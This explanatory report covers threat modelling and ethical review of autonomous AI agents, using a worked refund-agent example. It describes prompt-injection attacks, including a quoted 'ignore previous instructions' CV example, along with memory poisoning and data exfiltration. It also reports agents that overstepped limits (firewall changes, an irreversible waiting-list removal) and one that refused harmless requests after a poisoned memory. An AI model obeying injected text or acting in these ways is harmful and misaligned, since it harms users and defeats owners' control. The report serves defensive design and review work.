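# Threat modelling and ethical review in the development of autonomous AI agents

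## Agents, review gates and a worked example

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, memory and permissions, which chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and pay out money, often with nobody watching each step. A reader can disregard a chatbot's wrong sentence, but an agent's mistake may delete a file or send a payment. For this reason, teams that build agents increasingly review them before testing, releasing or changing them.

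The two main kinds of review are threat modelling and ethical review. Threat modelling means working systematically from a description of a system to find ways someone could attack or abuse it, and deciding what to do about each. Ethical review means judging whether and how to build a system, given its purpose, the people it affects and who is accountable for it. Safety engineers, AI developers and the people who operate agents have other proposals, and part of the disagreement among all these groups is about what an agent is and where it goes wrong.

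### The parts of an agent

Agents have no settled definition, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a useful list of their parts. The model reads and produces text, including plans. The developer's instructions, written in ordinary language, set the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier work. Tools are functions that let the model search a database, send an email or make a payment, and each tool's permissions determine whether it can only read information or also make changes. Most agents also have a log and controls, such as a rule that a person must approve certain actions.

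Ordinary software, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the harness, ties the parts together in a loop. The harness gives the model its goal, instructions and any relevant memory. The model replies with a request to use a tool. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and picks its next step. The loop continues until the model finishes or meets a stopping condition. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition that people check on the system far less often than it acts, a condition that matters for reviewers.

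IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, which discussions of "autonomy" often conflate. Action-space is the range of things the agent's tools and permissions let it do. Autonomy is how much the agent decides for itself, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how closely people are involved. At the lowest level of autonomy, a person approves every action. At intermediate levels, the agent asks before significant steps, or only before critical ones such as a payment above a set amount. At the highest level, people only observe and perhaps audit afterwards. An agent that may read every file on a system but write to none has a lot of autonomy but a small action-space.

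Greater autonomy changes the reviewer's job from checking a single output to checking a series of actions. If a task takes twenty steps, each with an independent 1% chance of error, about 18% of tasks will contain at least one error, and later steps may build on it before anyone looks. Syed and colleagues add that agents meet situations their designers never anticipated, so a reviewer cannot rely on a list of expected inputs. The reviewer can instead ask, for each kind of action, how bad an error would be and who would notice it.

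IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore company that sells workplace automation, did this for its own IT helpdesk. The company scored each type of request on how severe an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, with only periodic audits. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes.

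### Prompt injection

The model receives everything it reads in the loop as one run of text, whether it is the owner's instructions or a stranger's email. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. The model should treat each CV only as data, but it may obey hidden text in which a candidate tells it to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

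Databases once had a similar flaw, which programmers fixed by marking input as data so that the database never executes it. A language model has no way to mark input like this, because it only predicts the next fragment of text from the text so far. David C concludes that the flaw in language models may never go away entirely and that designers should concentrate on limiting what a deceived model can do.

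Measured attack success rates vary widely with the model and the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models of late 2025. About 8,600 attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for the most resistant to 8.5% for the least. Entrants could read the agent's conversation before writing their attacks, which few real attackers can do. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a higher average success rate, 19.6% across 19 models, on long command-line tasks, though several of those models were small or old.

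Newer models do much better. Anthropic's Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and in a broader test attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after fifteen tries. That rate is low, but an attacker can make many more than fifteen tries, with almost no effort, against an agent that reads a public mailbox.

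A limit written only into the agent's instructions is therefore weak. *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten frontier models bypassed policies set by users and lifted spending caps. David C favours the design rule that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party.

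### Threats, hazards and harms by design

Prompt injection is a threat, meaning that it needs an adversary. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss in bad enough conditions, whether or not anyone is attacking. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, discussed press reports of an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, then could not undo the removal. Nobody had attacked the assistant, but it had done what the user asked in a way the user had not approved.

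*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar drift in an open-source personal agent. Asked for a basic security check, the agent went on to change the firewall and restart services until the system became inaccessible, although each step looked reasonable on its own.

Agents can also cause harm while working as intended. IMDA gives the example of pricing agents at rival firms that monitor one another's prices until they all settle at a higher level. On a smaller scale, a shop's agent might correctly apply a rule against refunds more than 30 days after purchase and refuse a customer whose parcel arrived on day 31. Neither a security test nor a search for malfunctions would catch this, because the agent followed its rule correctly. The fault, if there is one, lies in the rule and in the decision to let software apply it without discretion.

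The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI risks along roughly these lines, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, though its last category concerns effects on whole societies, such as lost jobs.

Whether an event counts as a threat or a hazard depends on whose system the reviewer is examining. From the gym's perspective, the booking assistant was the intruder. Memory also blurs the distinction. Deng and colleagues planted a false rule in an agent's memory, and the agent kept refusing harmless requests in later sessions, when no attacker was present. The distinction is still useful because it determines what a reviewer looks for. For example, an analyst who asks only who would want to attack the booking assistant has no reason to think about the waiting list.

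### What makes a review a gate

A review gate is a point in development that work may not pass until a decision-maker with the power to stop it has judged the required evidence against stated criteria. Without criteria, the review is only a discussion. Even a reviewer who gives good advice can't hold the work back without the power to stop it.

Syed and colleagues propose a review gate after each of six phases, from specification to monitoring. To leave the evaluation phase, for example, a team must produce evidence including a report from people who deliberately attacked the agent and a register of remaining risks. No critical failure can be unresolved, and "the responsible party" must accept the remaining risk. Work that fails goes back a phase. The scheme describes the evidence in detail but is much vaguer about who the responsible party is. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that nobody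 has yet tested whether the scheme improves anything.

Four placings cover most of what can go wrong between an idea and a running agent.

| Gate | Evidence | Criterion for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Purpose, people affected, tools and permissions, expected threats and hazards | The purpose is acceptable and every permission has a reason |
| Before testing | Test plan and a description of the test environment | No test can reach real customers, money or outside systems |
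| Before release | Test results, remaining risks, a plan for switching the agent off | No critical failure is open, and a named person accepts the remaining risks |
| On any change of model, tool or permission | The change, and repeated tests | The earlier approval still holds for the changed system |

The gate before testing matters because a test that uses live tools can do real damage. The last gate is the easiest to forget. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance by six cyber security agencies in five countries, describes a scenario in which a company checks a purchasing agent's broad permissions only when it first installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the purchasing agent's workflow, inherits all of the agent's access, and uses its trusted identity to alter contracts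 and approve payments.

### The refund agent

A small invented case allows a comparison of review methods on equal terms. An online shop that sells household goods wants an agent to handle refunds. The idea is fairly ordinary. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business has added refund processing to its customer service agents.

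| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Task | Read customers' emails, decide refund requests, reply |
| Model | A commercial model, rented from an AI developer that updates it from time to time |
| Instructions | Refund items that are faulty, missing or returned within 30 days of purchase; one refund per order; pass unclear cases to staff |
| Email tool | Reads the whole customer inbox; replies to the sender only |
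| Order tool | Reads any customer's orders, including names and addresses; cannot change them |
| Payment tool | Refunds up to $100 at a time, only to the card that paid |
| Memory | The agent's own notes on past cases, kept for a year, which it consults when a similar email arrives |
| Daily volume | 500 emails, of which 150 ask for a refund: the agent pays 100, refuses 30 and passes 20 to staff |
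| Human involvement | Staff decide refunds above $100 and unclear cases; a supervisor reads 50 of the agent's refund decisions a week |
| Log | Every tool call, with the email that preceded it |
| Owner | The head of customer service |

The payment software enforces the $100 limit and the return to the original card, so both hold whatever the model decides. The other refund rules, including one refund per order, exist only in the instructions. The average refund is $35, and a normal day's total is $3,500. But the software doesn't limit the number of refunds, and a $100 refund for every email would cost the shop $50,000 in a day. The supervisor sees about one in eighteen of the agent's decisions.

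This is a moderate-risk case by most of IMDA's risk factors. The sums are small, but the agent reads text from strangers, has access to personal data, has persistent memory and makes payments that the shop would struggle to recover. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so a cautious reader might not build this one at all.

### Five views of what reviews should be

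Security specialists developed threat modelling for ordinary software, and they would treat the refund agent as another system that someone will attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want AI security kept within established cyber security. Ethical review has roots in the committees that vet research on human subjects, and its advocates would first ask whether the shop should delegate these decisions and what a wrongly refused customer can do. Safety engineers would examine staff and software together, using hazard analysis and the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Both methods come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. AI developers look to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in the model itself at which they have promised extra safeguards or a halt. Bengio and colleagues count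 12 developers that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Advocates of runtime controls, which descend from access control and monitoring in computing, expect any advance review to miss something, so they want limits enforced while the agent works.

They part on these questions:

- How much of what can go wrong do analysts find from a description, before the system runs?
- Does an agent that passes its tests behave the same way after release?
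- Which of the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 could a review have prevented?
- Can reviewers change or stop a decision, or do they mostly record one that others have already made?
- Do the methods of aviation, nuclear power, process plants and medical devices carry over to a product whose model, tools and permissions keep changing?

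## Threat modelling as a step in secure software development

Most of an agent is ordinary software. The refund agent's three tools are functions like those shops have used for decades, its memory is a database, and its harness is a short loop. Only the model is new, and the shop rents it. Many security engineers conclude that agents need no new kind of review. They already have threat modelling, which turns a description of a system into a list of jobs for its developers, and they can use it without understanding how a model reasons.

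Threat modelling can also catch flaws before the software is built. A payment tool with no daily limit, for example, is cheap to fix while it exists only in a diagram. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, the company's current guidance for developers, advises doing this work early, since adding security afterwards costs much more and carries more risk.

### How Microsoft made it a required step

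The security engineer Adam Shostack, in *20 Years of STRIDE*, traces the method to a paper that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg published in an internal Microsoft journal on 1 April 1999. According to Microsoft's timeline, the rise of malware and a memo from Bill Gates then led to the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of security tasks for each stage of a product's development. The company made the SDL compulsory in 2004. Teams had to produce threat models of every new feature and of the product as a whole.

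Few of the people who had to do threat modelling at Microsoft were security specialists. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), which covers the company's first decade of threat modelling, Shostack estimated that most had received at most two hours of training in recent years. He was then in charge of this part of the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). Some earlier versions of the method had as many as eleven steps, but the one he describes has four: draw the system, list the threats, choose mitigations and check the result.

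In February 2026, Microsoft extended the SDL to AI systems, adding six areas: threat modelling for AI, monitoring, memory protection, agent identity and permissions, model publishing, and shutdown mechanisms (Microsoft, 2026).

### From diagram to check

Shostack later reduced the method to four questions: what is the team working on, what can go wrong, what will the team do about it, and did the team do a good enough job? OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, takes these questions from the *Threat Modeling Manifesto* in its guide *Agentic AI* (2025).

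The team answers the opening question with a data-flow diagram of external entities (people and systems outside the team's control), processes (running code), data stores, and the data flows that connect them. The analyst then draws dotted lines, called trust boundaries, between elements with different privileges. Shostack says a typical diagram has 10 to 150 elements, and that most of its complexity comes from the detail needed to show what crosses a boundary.

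To find what can go wrong, the analyst takes each element in turn and looks for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE:

- Spoofing: a false claim of identity.
- Tampering: an unauthorised change to data.
- Repudiation: doing something and then denying it.
- Information disclosure: a leak to someone with no right to the data.
- Denial of service: crashing or overloading the system.
- Elevation of privilege: gaining powers that one should not have.

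The categories that apply depend on the element. A running process can face all six, while a data flow or data store mainly faces tampering, disclosure and denial of service. Repudiation also matters for logs, because an attacker may delete the record of what happened. For external entities, the relevant threats are spoofing and repudiation. Two of Shostack's colleagues derived these pairings from security flaws that Microsoft had already dealt with, and he did not claim that they would suit every organisation.

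Microsoft has since changed its advice on how much a beginner can rely on a checklist. Shostack found that telling engineers to think like an attacker meant nothing to many of them, and compared it to asking a security expert to think like a professional chef. Microsoft now calls thinking like an attacker the most important and most difficult part of threat modelling, and warns that STRIDE alone may miss serious design flaws. It recommends a meeting of at least two hours in which developers, testers, product owners and security staff challenge the design's assumptions, for example that every logged-in user means well.

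Ranking is the least settled step. For a time, Microsoft scored threats with DREAD, which rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Shostack objected that the numbers had no defined scales, so guesses could look like calculations. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* also drops the common practice of multiplying impact by likelihood, because rare events happen often in a busy system. The refund agent, for example, reads 182,500 emails a year, so a failure that affects one email in 10,000 would happen about 18 times. The paper recommends setting priority by impact and using likelihood to choose the response, with human review for rare and severe failures and automatic controls for frequent ones.

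The team chooses a mitigation for each threat, and Shostack ranks the options by preference. The best is to redesign the system to eliminate the threat. Standard defences such as access controls come second, followed by custom-built defences, which need caution. The last option is to accept the risk under a stated policy. For the refund agent, removing its free-text memory would be a redesign, while a home-made filter for spotting malicious emails would be a custom defence.

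Finally, reviewers check that the diagram matches the finished code, that someone has examined every element and that every threat has a mitigation. Testers then try to defeat the mitigations. When an anonymous reviewer asked for evidence that this was the right approach, Shostack replied that he claimed only that it was useful. In later experiments, researchers have counted how many threats analysts find.

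### A threat model of the refund agent

The refund agent's diagram has 13 elements, not counting the data flows. The external entities are customers, shop staff, the payment provider and the AI developer's model service. The processes are the harness and the three tools. The data stores are the inbox, the orders, the memory, the instructions and the log.

One trust boundary runs between the public and the inbox, and another between the shop and the AI developer. A reviewer new to agents might leave out a third, between the model's output and the tools. The agent's memory also needs a boundary, because its notes may repeat what a stranger wrote months earlier.

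An analyst working through the diagram might record these eight threats, here in rough order of impact.

| Threat | STRIDE category | Mitigation in the design |
|---|---|---|
| An email leads the agent to pay refunds on many orders | Elevation of privilege | Each email gives access to one order; staff must release any refunds beyond $5,000 a day |
| A reply reveals another customer's name and address | Information disclosure | The order tool opens only orders that belong to the sender |
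| A false precedent in the agent's notes changes later decisions | Tampering | Software writes the notes in fixed fields, with no text copied from emails |
| Customers' data leaks from the AI developer | Information disclosure | Software removes names and addresses before the text leaves the shop; the contract limits storage |
| An email persuades the agent to refund the same order twice | Tampering | The payment software refuses a second refund |
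| A flood of unclear cases leads tired staff to approve without reading | Denial of service | A limit on open cases per customer; the largest claims go to the front of the queue |
| Someone asks for a refund in a customer's name | Spoofing | The customer confirms the request from their shop account |
| The shop cannot show why the agent paid or refused | Repudiation | A log that the agent cannot edit, with the model version and the notes it used |

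Several of these mitigations move a rule out of the agent's instructions and into ordinary software. For example, a persuasive email might override the instruction "one refund per order", so the payment tool enforces it instead. The $5,000 daily limit leaves room above a normal day's $3,500 but caps the loss if everything goes wrong. Without it, losses could exceed $50,000 because a single email could lead to several payments.

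An attacker could email the refund agent and receive customers' addresses in the reply. This threat is easy to overlook because the email tool replies only to the sender. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, a guide based on his own reviews of agent systems, Schneider (2026) recommends a check that he credits to the programmer Simon Willison. A reviewer looks for any session that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, and removes one of the three. The refund agent as specified combines all three. It can't do its job without reading and answering emails, so the shop has to limit the private data the agent can access.

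A list of threats doesn't show how they combine. For that, analysts draw an attack tree, which puts the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it down into the conditions for reaching it. At each branch the analyst marks whether the attacker needs every condition below or only one. A small tree for the largest loss looks like this:

- The shop pays out a large sum in refunds it does not owe (the attacker needs both conditions)
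  - The model requests the refunds (either cause is enough)
    - An email deceives the model
    - A false note in memory misleads the model
  - The money leaves the shop (the attacker needs both conditions)
    - The payment software accepts the requests
    - Nobody notices until the total is large

A defender who focuses on the model has to block both causes every time. Even at 0.5% per attempt, the lowest success rate that Dziemian and colleagues recorded, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. On the payment side, the defender only has to make one of the two conditions false. Both are true in the shop as first specified, because the software accepts any number of $100 refunds and the supervisor reads only 50 decisions a week. A daily limit in the payment software blocks every path in the tree, whatever the model does.

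### What the agent catalogues add

An analyst can use STRIDE to look for tampering with a data store, but would not learn from its six categories that an ordinary customer email could corrupt an agent's memory. Several organisations have published catalogues of such threats, which differ mainly in their arrangement.

OWASP lists 17 threats to agents, from memory poisoning to compromised components, with mitigations for each. The analyst identifies the relevant ones by answering a series of questions, beginning with whether the agent chooses its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory. The four threats about communication and trust between agents do not apply to the refund agent, because it works alone.

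OWASP also works through example systems, including one similar to the refund agent. In that example, an agent handles employees' expense claims, and an attacker keeps submitting slightly altered false claims until the agent treats the pattern as normal. In another scenario, false refund policies enter a memory that several customer service agents share. OWASP doesn't tie the list to any particular method, so a team can keep using STRIDE and take ideas from the list.

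OWASP's shorter list is for a wider audience. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced ten risks in December 2025, including hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and rogue agents. They describe the list as a response to real events and say the risks are not theoretical, but in their announcement they name an incident for only six of the ten. The four without a named incident include spoofed messages between agents and cascading failures.

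Auditors can also use the Top 10. Schneider reports that in May 2026 OWASP mapped it to AIUC-1, a standard under which outside auditors certify agents. The mapping comes with a warning that a relevant requirement may not be sufficient. The mapping also goes out of date quickly, because the standard changes every quarter. Schneider found that it still cited a requirement on approving system changes after the standard's publisher had retired that requirement.

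OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications Guide 1.0* (2025) gave builders technical recommendations to accompany the threat list. *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, published on 10 November 2026, covers architecture, identity and access, runtime protection, the supply chain and testing, for both single agents and groups of agents.

MAESTRO, which Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides an agent system into seven layers:

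1. Foundation models
2. Data operations
3. Agent frameworks
4. Deployment and infrastructure
5. Evaluation and observability
6. Security and compliance
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and other agents

The layers help an analyst notice what a diagram leaves out. The fifth layer, for instance, would prompt the analyst to ask whether attackers could keep their actions out of the refund agent's log or the supervisor's weekly sample.

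Huang argues that STRIDE is too narrow to cover threats specific to AI, such as poisoned training data. Its categories do cover some of these threats, since poisoning data is tampering and impersonating an agent is spoofing. His case is stronger for an agent that pursues the wrong goal when nobody has attacked it, because none of STRIDE's six categories fits.

ATLAS, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, groups known techniques for attacking AI systems by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out. It also includes case studies. Testers can use it to plan realistic attacks.

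The false note in the refund agent's memory fits every scheme. In STRIDE it is tampering with a data store. It is the first threat on OWASP's long list and the sixth in its Top 10. In MAESTRO it belongs mostly to data operations, and in ATLAS it is a way for an attacker to keep access to the system. A small team gains little from recording all of these classifications, and could reasonably use STRIDE to examine the diagram and OWASP's long list for ideas about possible threats.

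The catalogues also extend threat modelling beyond attackers. OWASP includes agents that misinterpret their goals without any malicious input. Microsoft asks teams to consider accidental misuse and people's excessive trust in an AI system's answers, and to write down which actions the system must never take. But the scope is still limited. The refund agent's table omits the customer whose parcel arrived on day 31, and adding more attacks to the catalogues would not correct that omission.

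### Threat models in daily development

A threat model describes the system at the time of writing. It becomes outdated when developers add a tool, edit the instructions or switch on a new kind of memory without updating the document. Leath and Huang (2026) call this gap the real enemy in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*.

The usual way to keep a threat model current is to store it in the same repository as the code. A developer who adds a tool then updates the diagram and the threat table in the same proposal, and a colleague reviews all the changes together. Shostack's teams recorded threats as bugs and mitigations as features, because developers already knew how to handle both. Microsoft still considers a threat model incomplete until each finding has become a work item.

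Suppose the shop lets its agent issue discount vouchers. The code change is small, but the payment software's $5,000 daily limit doesn't cover vouchers. An attacker who can no longer extract refunds might extract vouchers instead. If developers had to revisit the threat model whenever they gave the agent a new tool or permission, they would consider this risk before release.

Leath and Huang built a scanner called TITO that automates part of threat modelling. It reads an agent's code, identifies its model calls, tools and memory, and lists threats by MAESTRO layer. They tried it on a representative assistant that could run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds, it mapped 24 assets and 169 data flows and reported nine threats. The most telling result was that nothing checked the model's output before the tools acted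 on it.

A team can run the scanner on every pull request (a proposed change to the code) and fail the build if it reports a critical threat. The scanner can also show only the threats that the change introduces, so that developers don't learn to ignore a long, familiar list.

Leath and Huang are describing their own tool, and they give no figures for false alarms or missed threats. They report that every agent with access to tools has critical findings. A build that fails on any critical finding would block all such agents unless the team checks only the changes or lets someone accept the remaining findings. For one moderately complex agent, the scanner recommended 204 mitigations, which is more than most teams would read carefully.

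Build checks also miss any change that doesn't pass through the build. The refund agent's model belongs to an AI developer, which updates it from time to time on its own servers without creating a pull request at the shop. The shop can partly address this by requesting one exact version of the model and naming it in a file in the repository. Moving to a new version then requires changing that file, which triggers a review.

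Someone must still sign off on the threat model. Shostack reports that named individuals at Microsoft had to confirm that a threat model included all the trust boundaries and accurately described what the team was building. At the shop, an engineer can confirm that the diagram matches the code, but only the head of customer service, who owns the agent, can accept the risk of losing $5,000 in a day.

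### Trust boundaries that move

The main objection to threat modelling for agents is that an agent's trust boundaries don't stay where the analyst drew them. Leath and Huang argue that in ordinary software the web server always calls the database in the same few ways, whereas an agent may respond to one message by reading a file, running a command, querying a database and sending the results elsewhere. Each step crosses a different boundary, and the model chooses the steps as it goes. Microsoft likewise writes that AI systems collapse the clear trust boundaries of conventional software, and that agents change faster than traditional reviews can keep up with. On this view, a diagram drawn before release can't show the route an agent will take.

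Defenders of threat modelling can reply that the team doesn't need to predict the model's route to draw the diagram. The shop doesn't control the model, so a data-flow diagram treats it as an external entity and its output as untrusted input. The team draws the trust boundary at the tool call. However strangely the model behaves, it can affect the world only through a known set of tools, and ordinary software can check each request before acting on it.

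Much of the published advice supports this reply. Microsoft tells developers that data crossing a trust boundary may need to be validated or blocked. Its *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends narrow tool permissions and confirmation of high-risk actions, but notes that these controls add delay and work. Leath and Huang's own test case also supports the reply. They found a missing check between the model and its tools, which a conventional analyst would recognise once the boundary was on the diagram.

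One limit of this reply concerns sequences of actions. Schneider gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract data without the user clicking on anything. He argues that an analyst who applied STRIDE to each component separately could have passed them all, because each was working as designed. The attack is visible only to someone who follows the path from incoming email to outgoing data. In the refund agent, looking up an order and sending a reply are each legitimate, and the leak comes from doing one after the other. A check on the reply alone would need information about what the model had read. Going through a list of components therefore isn't enough. Threat modellers also need to analyse whole paths, which they can do.

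Checks at the tool call also can't establish whether a request is justified. The payment software can confirm that an order exists and that nobody has refunded it, but not that a vase arrived broken. A false claim can pass every check, as it could with a human clerk, so the shop has to accept some loss of this kind.

Agents with broad tools are the hardest to model. Some can pick up new tools while they work, so the diagram's list of tools is out of date by the end of the task. Others have a tool that runs any command on a computer. The check on those commands is at the right boundary but has few rules to apply, because nobody can specify every acceptable command the way a shop can specify an acceptable refund request. The team therefore has to restrict what the computer can reach or give the agent a narrower tool.

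## Ethical review of what an agent is for and whom it affects

Security analysts usually take the owner's purpose as given and look for ways to make the system depart from it, so their search leaves out harm that the owner intends or doesn't mind. Supporters of ethical review start from cases of this kind. A refund agent that no attacker could deceive would still refuse the customer whose parcel arrived on day 31. It might even refuse her more reliably, because a defence against persuasive attackers also works against customers with a good reason for an exception.

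Security teams can look for a wider range of threats, and Microsoft's guidance already covers accidental misuse. Deciding what to do about a threat is harder, because one option is to accept the risk. The head of customer service can accept the risk of losing $5,000 in a day because the shop bears that loss, but the loss from a wrongful refusal falls on a customer who hasn't been asked whether she accepts the risk.

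Agents also settle ethical questions that no person has considered. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, give the example of a coding agent that, in adding a feature to a program, also determines how long the feature keeps personal data and whether the new screen works for blind users. The developer who approves the change may notice neither. An ethical review requires someone to decide such things deliberately, after first asking whether the system should exist, whom it serves and who is responsible for what it does.

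### Five forms of ethical review

The oldest model is the research ethics committee, which American universities call an institutional review board. A researcher submits a plan before recruiting anyone. The committee weighs the risks to participants against the benefits, checks that they will give informed consent, and asks whether the choice of participants is fair. It can approve the plan, demand changes or reject it.

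These committees look only at people who take part in research. Under US rules, they should disregard the long-range effects of applying the findings. In *Ethics and Society Review*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) trace the focus on participants to the history of medical experiments on vulnerable people. A team that tested the refund agent on invented emails might have no human subjects, and so nothing for a committee to review.

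Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill this gap for research. According to the university's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), researchers attach a short statement to a grant proposal. It describes the main risks to society, to groups within it and to other societies, the principles for reducing those risks, and how the research design applies those principles. The funder judges scientific merit first and sends only the proposals it wants to fund to a panel of faculty from several disciplines. The panel comments on the plan, and the researchers revise it. They receive the money only after completing the process.

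In an example from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), researchers building a tool for doctors might promise to "augment, not replace" clinical judgement. The panel would ask what in the design makes that true, and what happens to patients with complex conditions if doctors rely on the tool anyway. If the remaining risks outweigh the benefits, the panel explains why to the researchers and informs the funder.

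By late 2024 the reviewers had handled more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. They recorded a risk of bias in 80% of the institute's projects, of deliberate misuse in 61% and of worsened inequality in 60%. Only deliberate misuse requires an adversary, so a search for attackers alone would probably miss many of these risks. Reviewers foresaw the risks in research proposals, and some may never materialise.

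IEEE 7000, a standard published in 2021 by the engineering association IEEE, describes how to address ethics while designing a product. The team describes how the system will operate and whom it will affect. It then works with those people or their representatives to identify which values the system could help or harm, using several ethical traditions so that the answer doesn't depend on just one. Managers rank the values and commit to them. The team then turns each value into requirements that engineers can implement and trace. For the refund agent, fairness might become "a refused customer can reach a person", and then "every refusal contains a link to staff, who answer within two working days".

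ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact. The organisation first decides when to assess, who does the work, who approves it, and which uses are sensitive enough to need closer attention. The assessors then describe the system, its data and its setting, list the people affected, and record likely benefits and harms, including those from malfunction and foreseeable misuse. They propose measures in response, obtain approval, and reassess when the system changes. The standard sets no threshold for approval, so the organisation has to decide for itself what would justify refusing it.

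Large companies can't give every product a full review, so some reserve it for products that meet set criteria. At Microsoft, a team must report a planned system to the company's Office of Responsible AI if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The office examines each reported system and can impose requirements beyond the company's general rules. The hardest cases go to senior staff.

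The refund agent would probably not set off any of these triggers, because no single $35 refund greatly affects anyone's life. Triggers based on the severity of one decision tend to miss small harms that an agent repeats thousands of times.

### An ethical review of the refund agent

The reviewer first asks why the shop wants the agent. Paying 100 valid claims a day without a wait benefits both customers and the shop, while refusing 30 a day mostly benefits the shop. The agent could pay the clear cases and leave every refusal to staff, who would then handle 50 cases a day instead of 20.

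The shop has a reason to look for wrongful payments because they cost it money, but a wrongful refusal saves it money and stays hidden unless the customer complains. If 5% of refusals were wrong, there would be about ten wrongful refusals a week, or 550 a year. At $35 each, the shop would keep about $19,000 a year that belongs to its customers. The supervisor's weekly sample of 50 decisions contains only about 12 refusals, so she would come across a wrongful one every week or two.

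These errors would affect some customers more than others. The 30 days run from purchase, so customers in remote places lose part of the period while the parcel travels. People who write the shop's language badly may describe a fault in a way the agent doesn't recognise. They may also be less likely to argue with a refusal, so a low number of complaints is poor evidence that refusals are fair.

Some of the values at stake conflict. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues note in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that an agent has no moods and could treat customers more consistently than tired staff, but that identical treatment can disadvantage people who need more help. Consistency can also reduce privacy, since an agent has to record past cases to treat new ones the same way. The refund agent keeps its notes for a year for this purpose.

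Security measures have side effects too. Under the threat model, customers must confirm requests from their shop account, which excludes anyone who bought as a guest. Staff handle the largest claims first, so people owed small sums wait longest. The $5,000 daily limit would delay honest claims after a faulty batch. A security reviewer might reasonably keep all three measures, but somebody should weigh these side effects first.

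The reviewer could approve the agent on these conditions:

| People affected | What could go wrong | Condition of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Customers whose parcels arrive late | The refund period runs out while the parcel travels | The 30 days run from delivery |
| Customers who write with difficulty | The agent misreads a valid claim | Testers send the same claims in fluent and in broken English, and the results match |
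| Customers without a shop account | They cannot confirm a request | Staff offer another way to confirm it |
| Customers whom the agent refuses | They do not know that software decided, or whom to ask | The refusal gives the rule and the facts behind it, discloses the AI and links to a person |
| People whom customers mention, such as the recipient of a gift | The shop stores details about them without their knowledge | The agent's notes contain no text from emails |
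| Staff who hear appeals | Pressure to save money or time shapes their decisions | No targets for refunds saved or cases closed |

Disclosure matters most when an agent refuses a customer's request. The customer needs to know that software made the decision, that it used 3 March as the purchase date, and that a person can overrule it. She learns little from a line at the foot of every email saying that the shop "uses AI".

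A complete log does not give people a way to appeal either. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that affected people can contest an agent's decision only if an institution recognises their right to do so and they have the means to use it. At the shop, this requires a deadline and a staff member with the authority to pay.

For the first three months, staff would also decide every refusal. After that, the agent could refuse clear cases alone if staff had disagreed with it in fewer than nine of the last month's 900 refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this approach of giving an agent autonomy only after it has proved reliable.

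The disagreement rate could also fall because staff have stopped paying attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest countering this by having people record their own decision before they see the agent's.

The final condition is that the head of customer service should answer for the agent but not be the only person to approve it, because wrongful refusals improve the department's budget.

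### Consent, responsibility and discretion

Ethical reviewers of ordinary software already ask about consent, responsibility and discretion. Autonomy makes all three harder.

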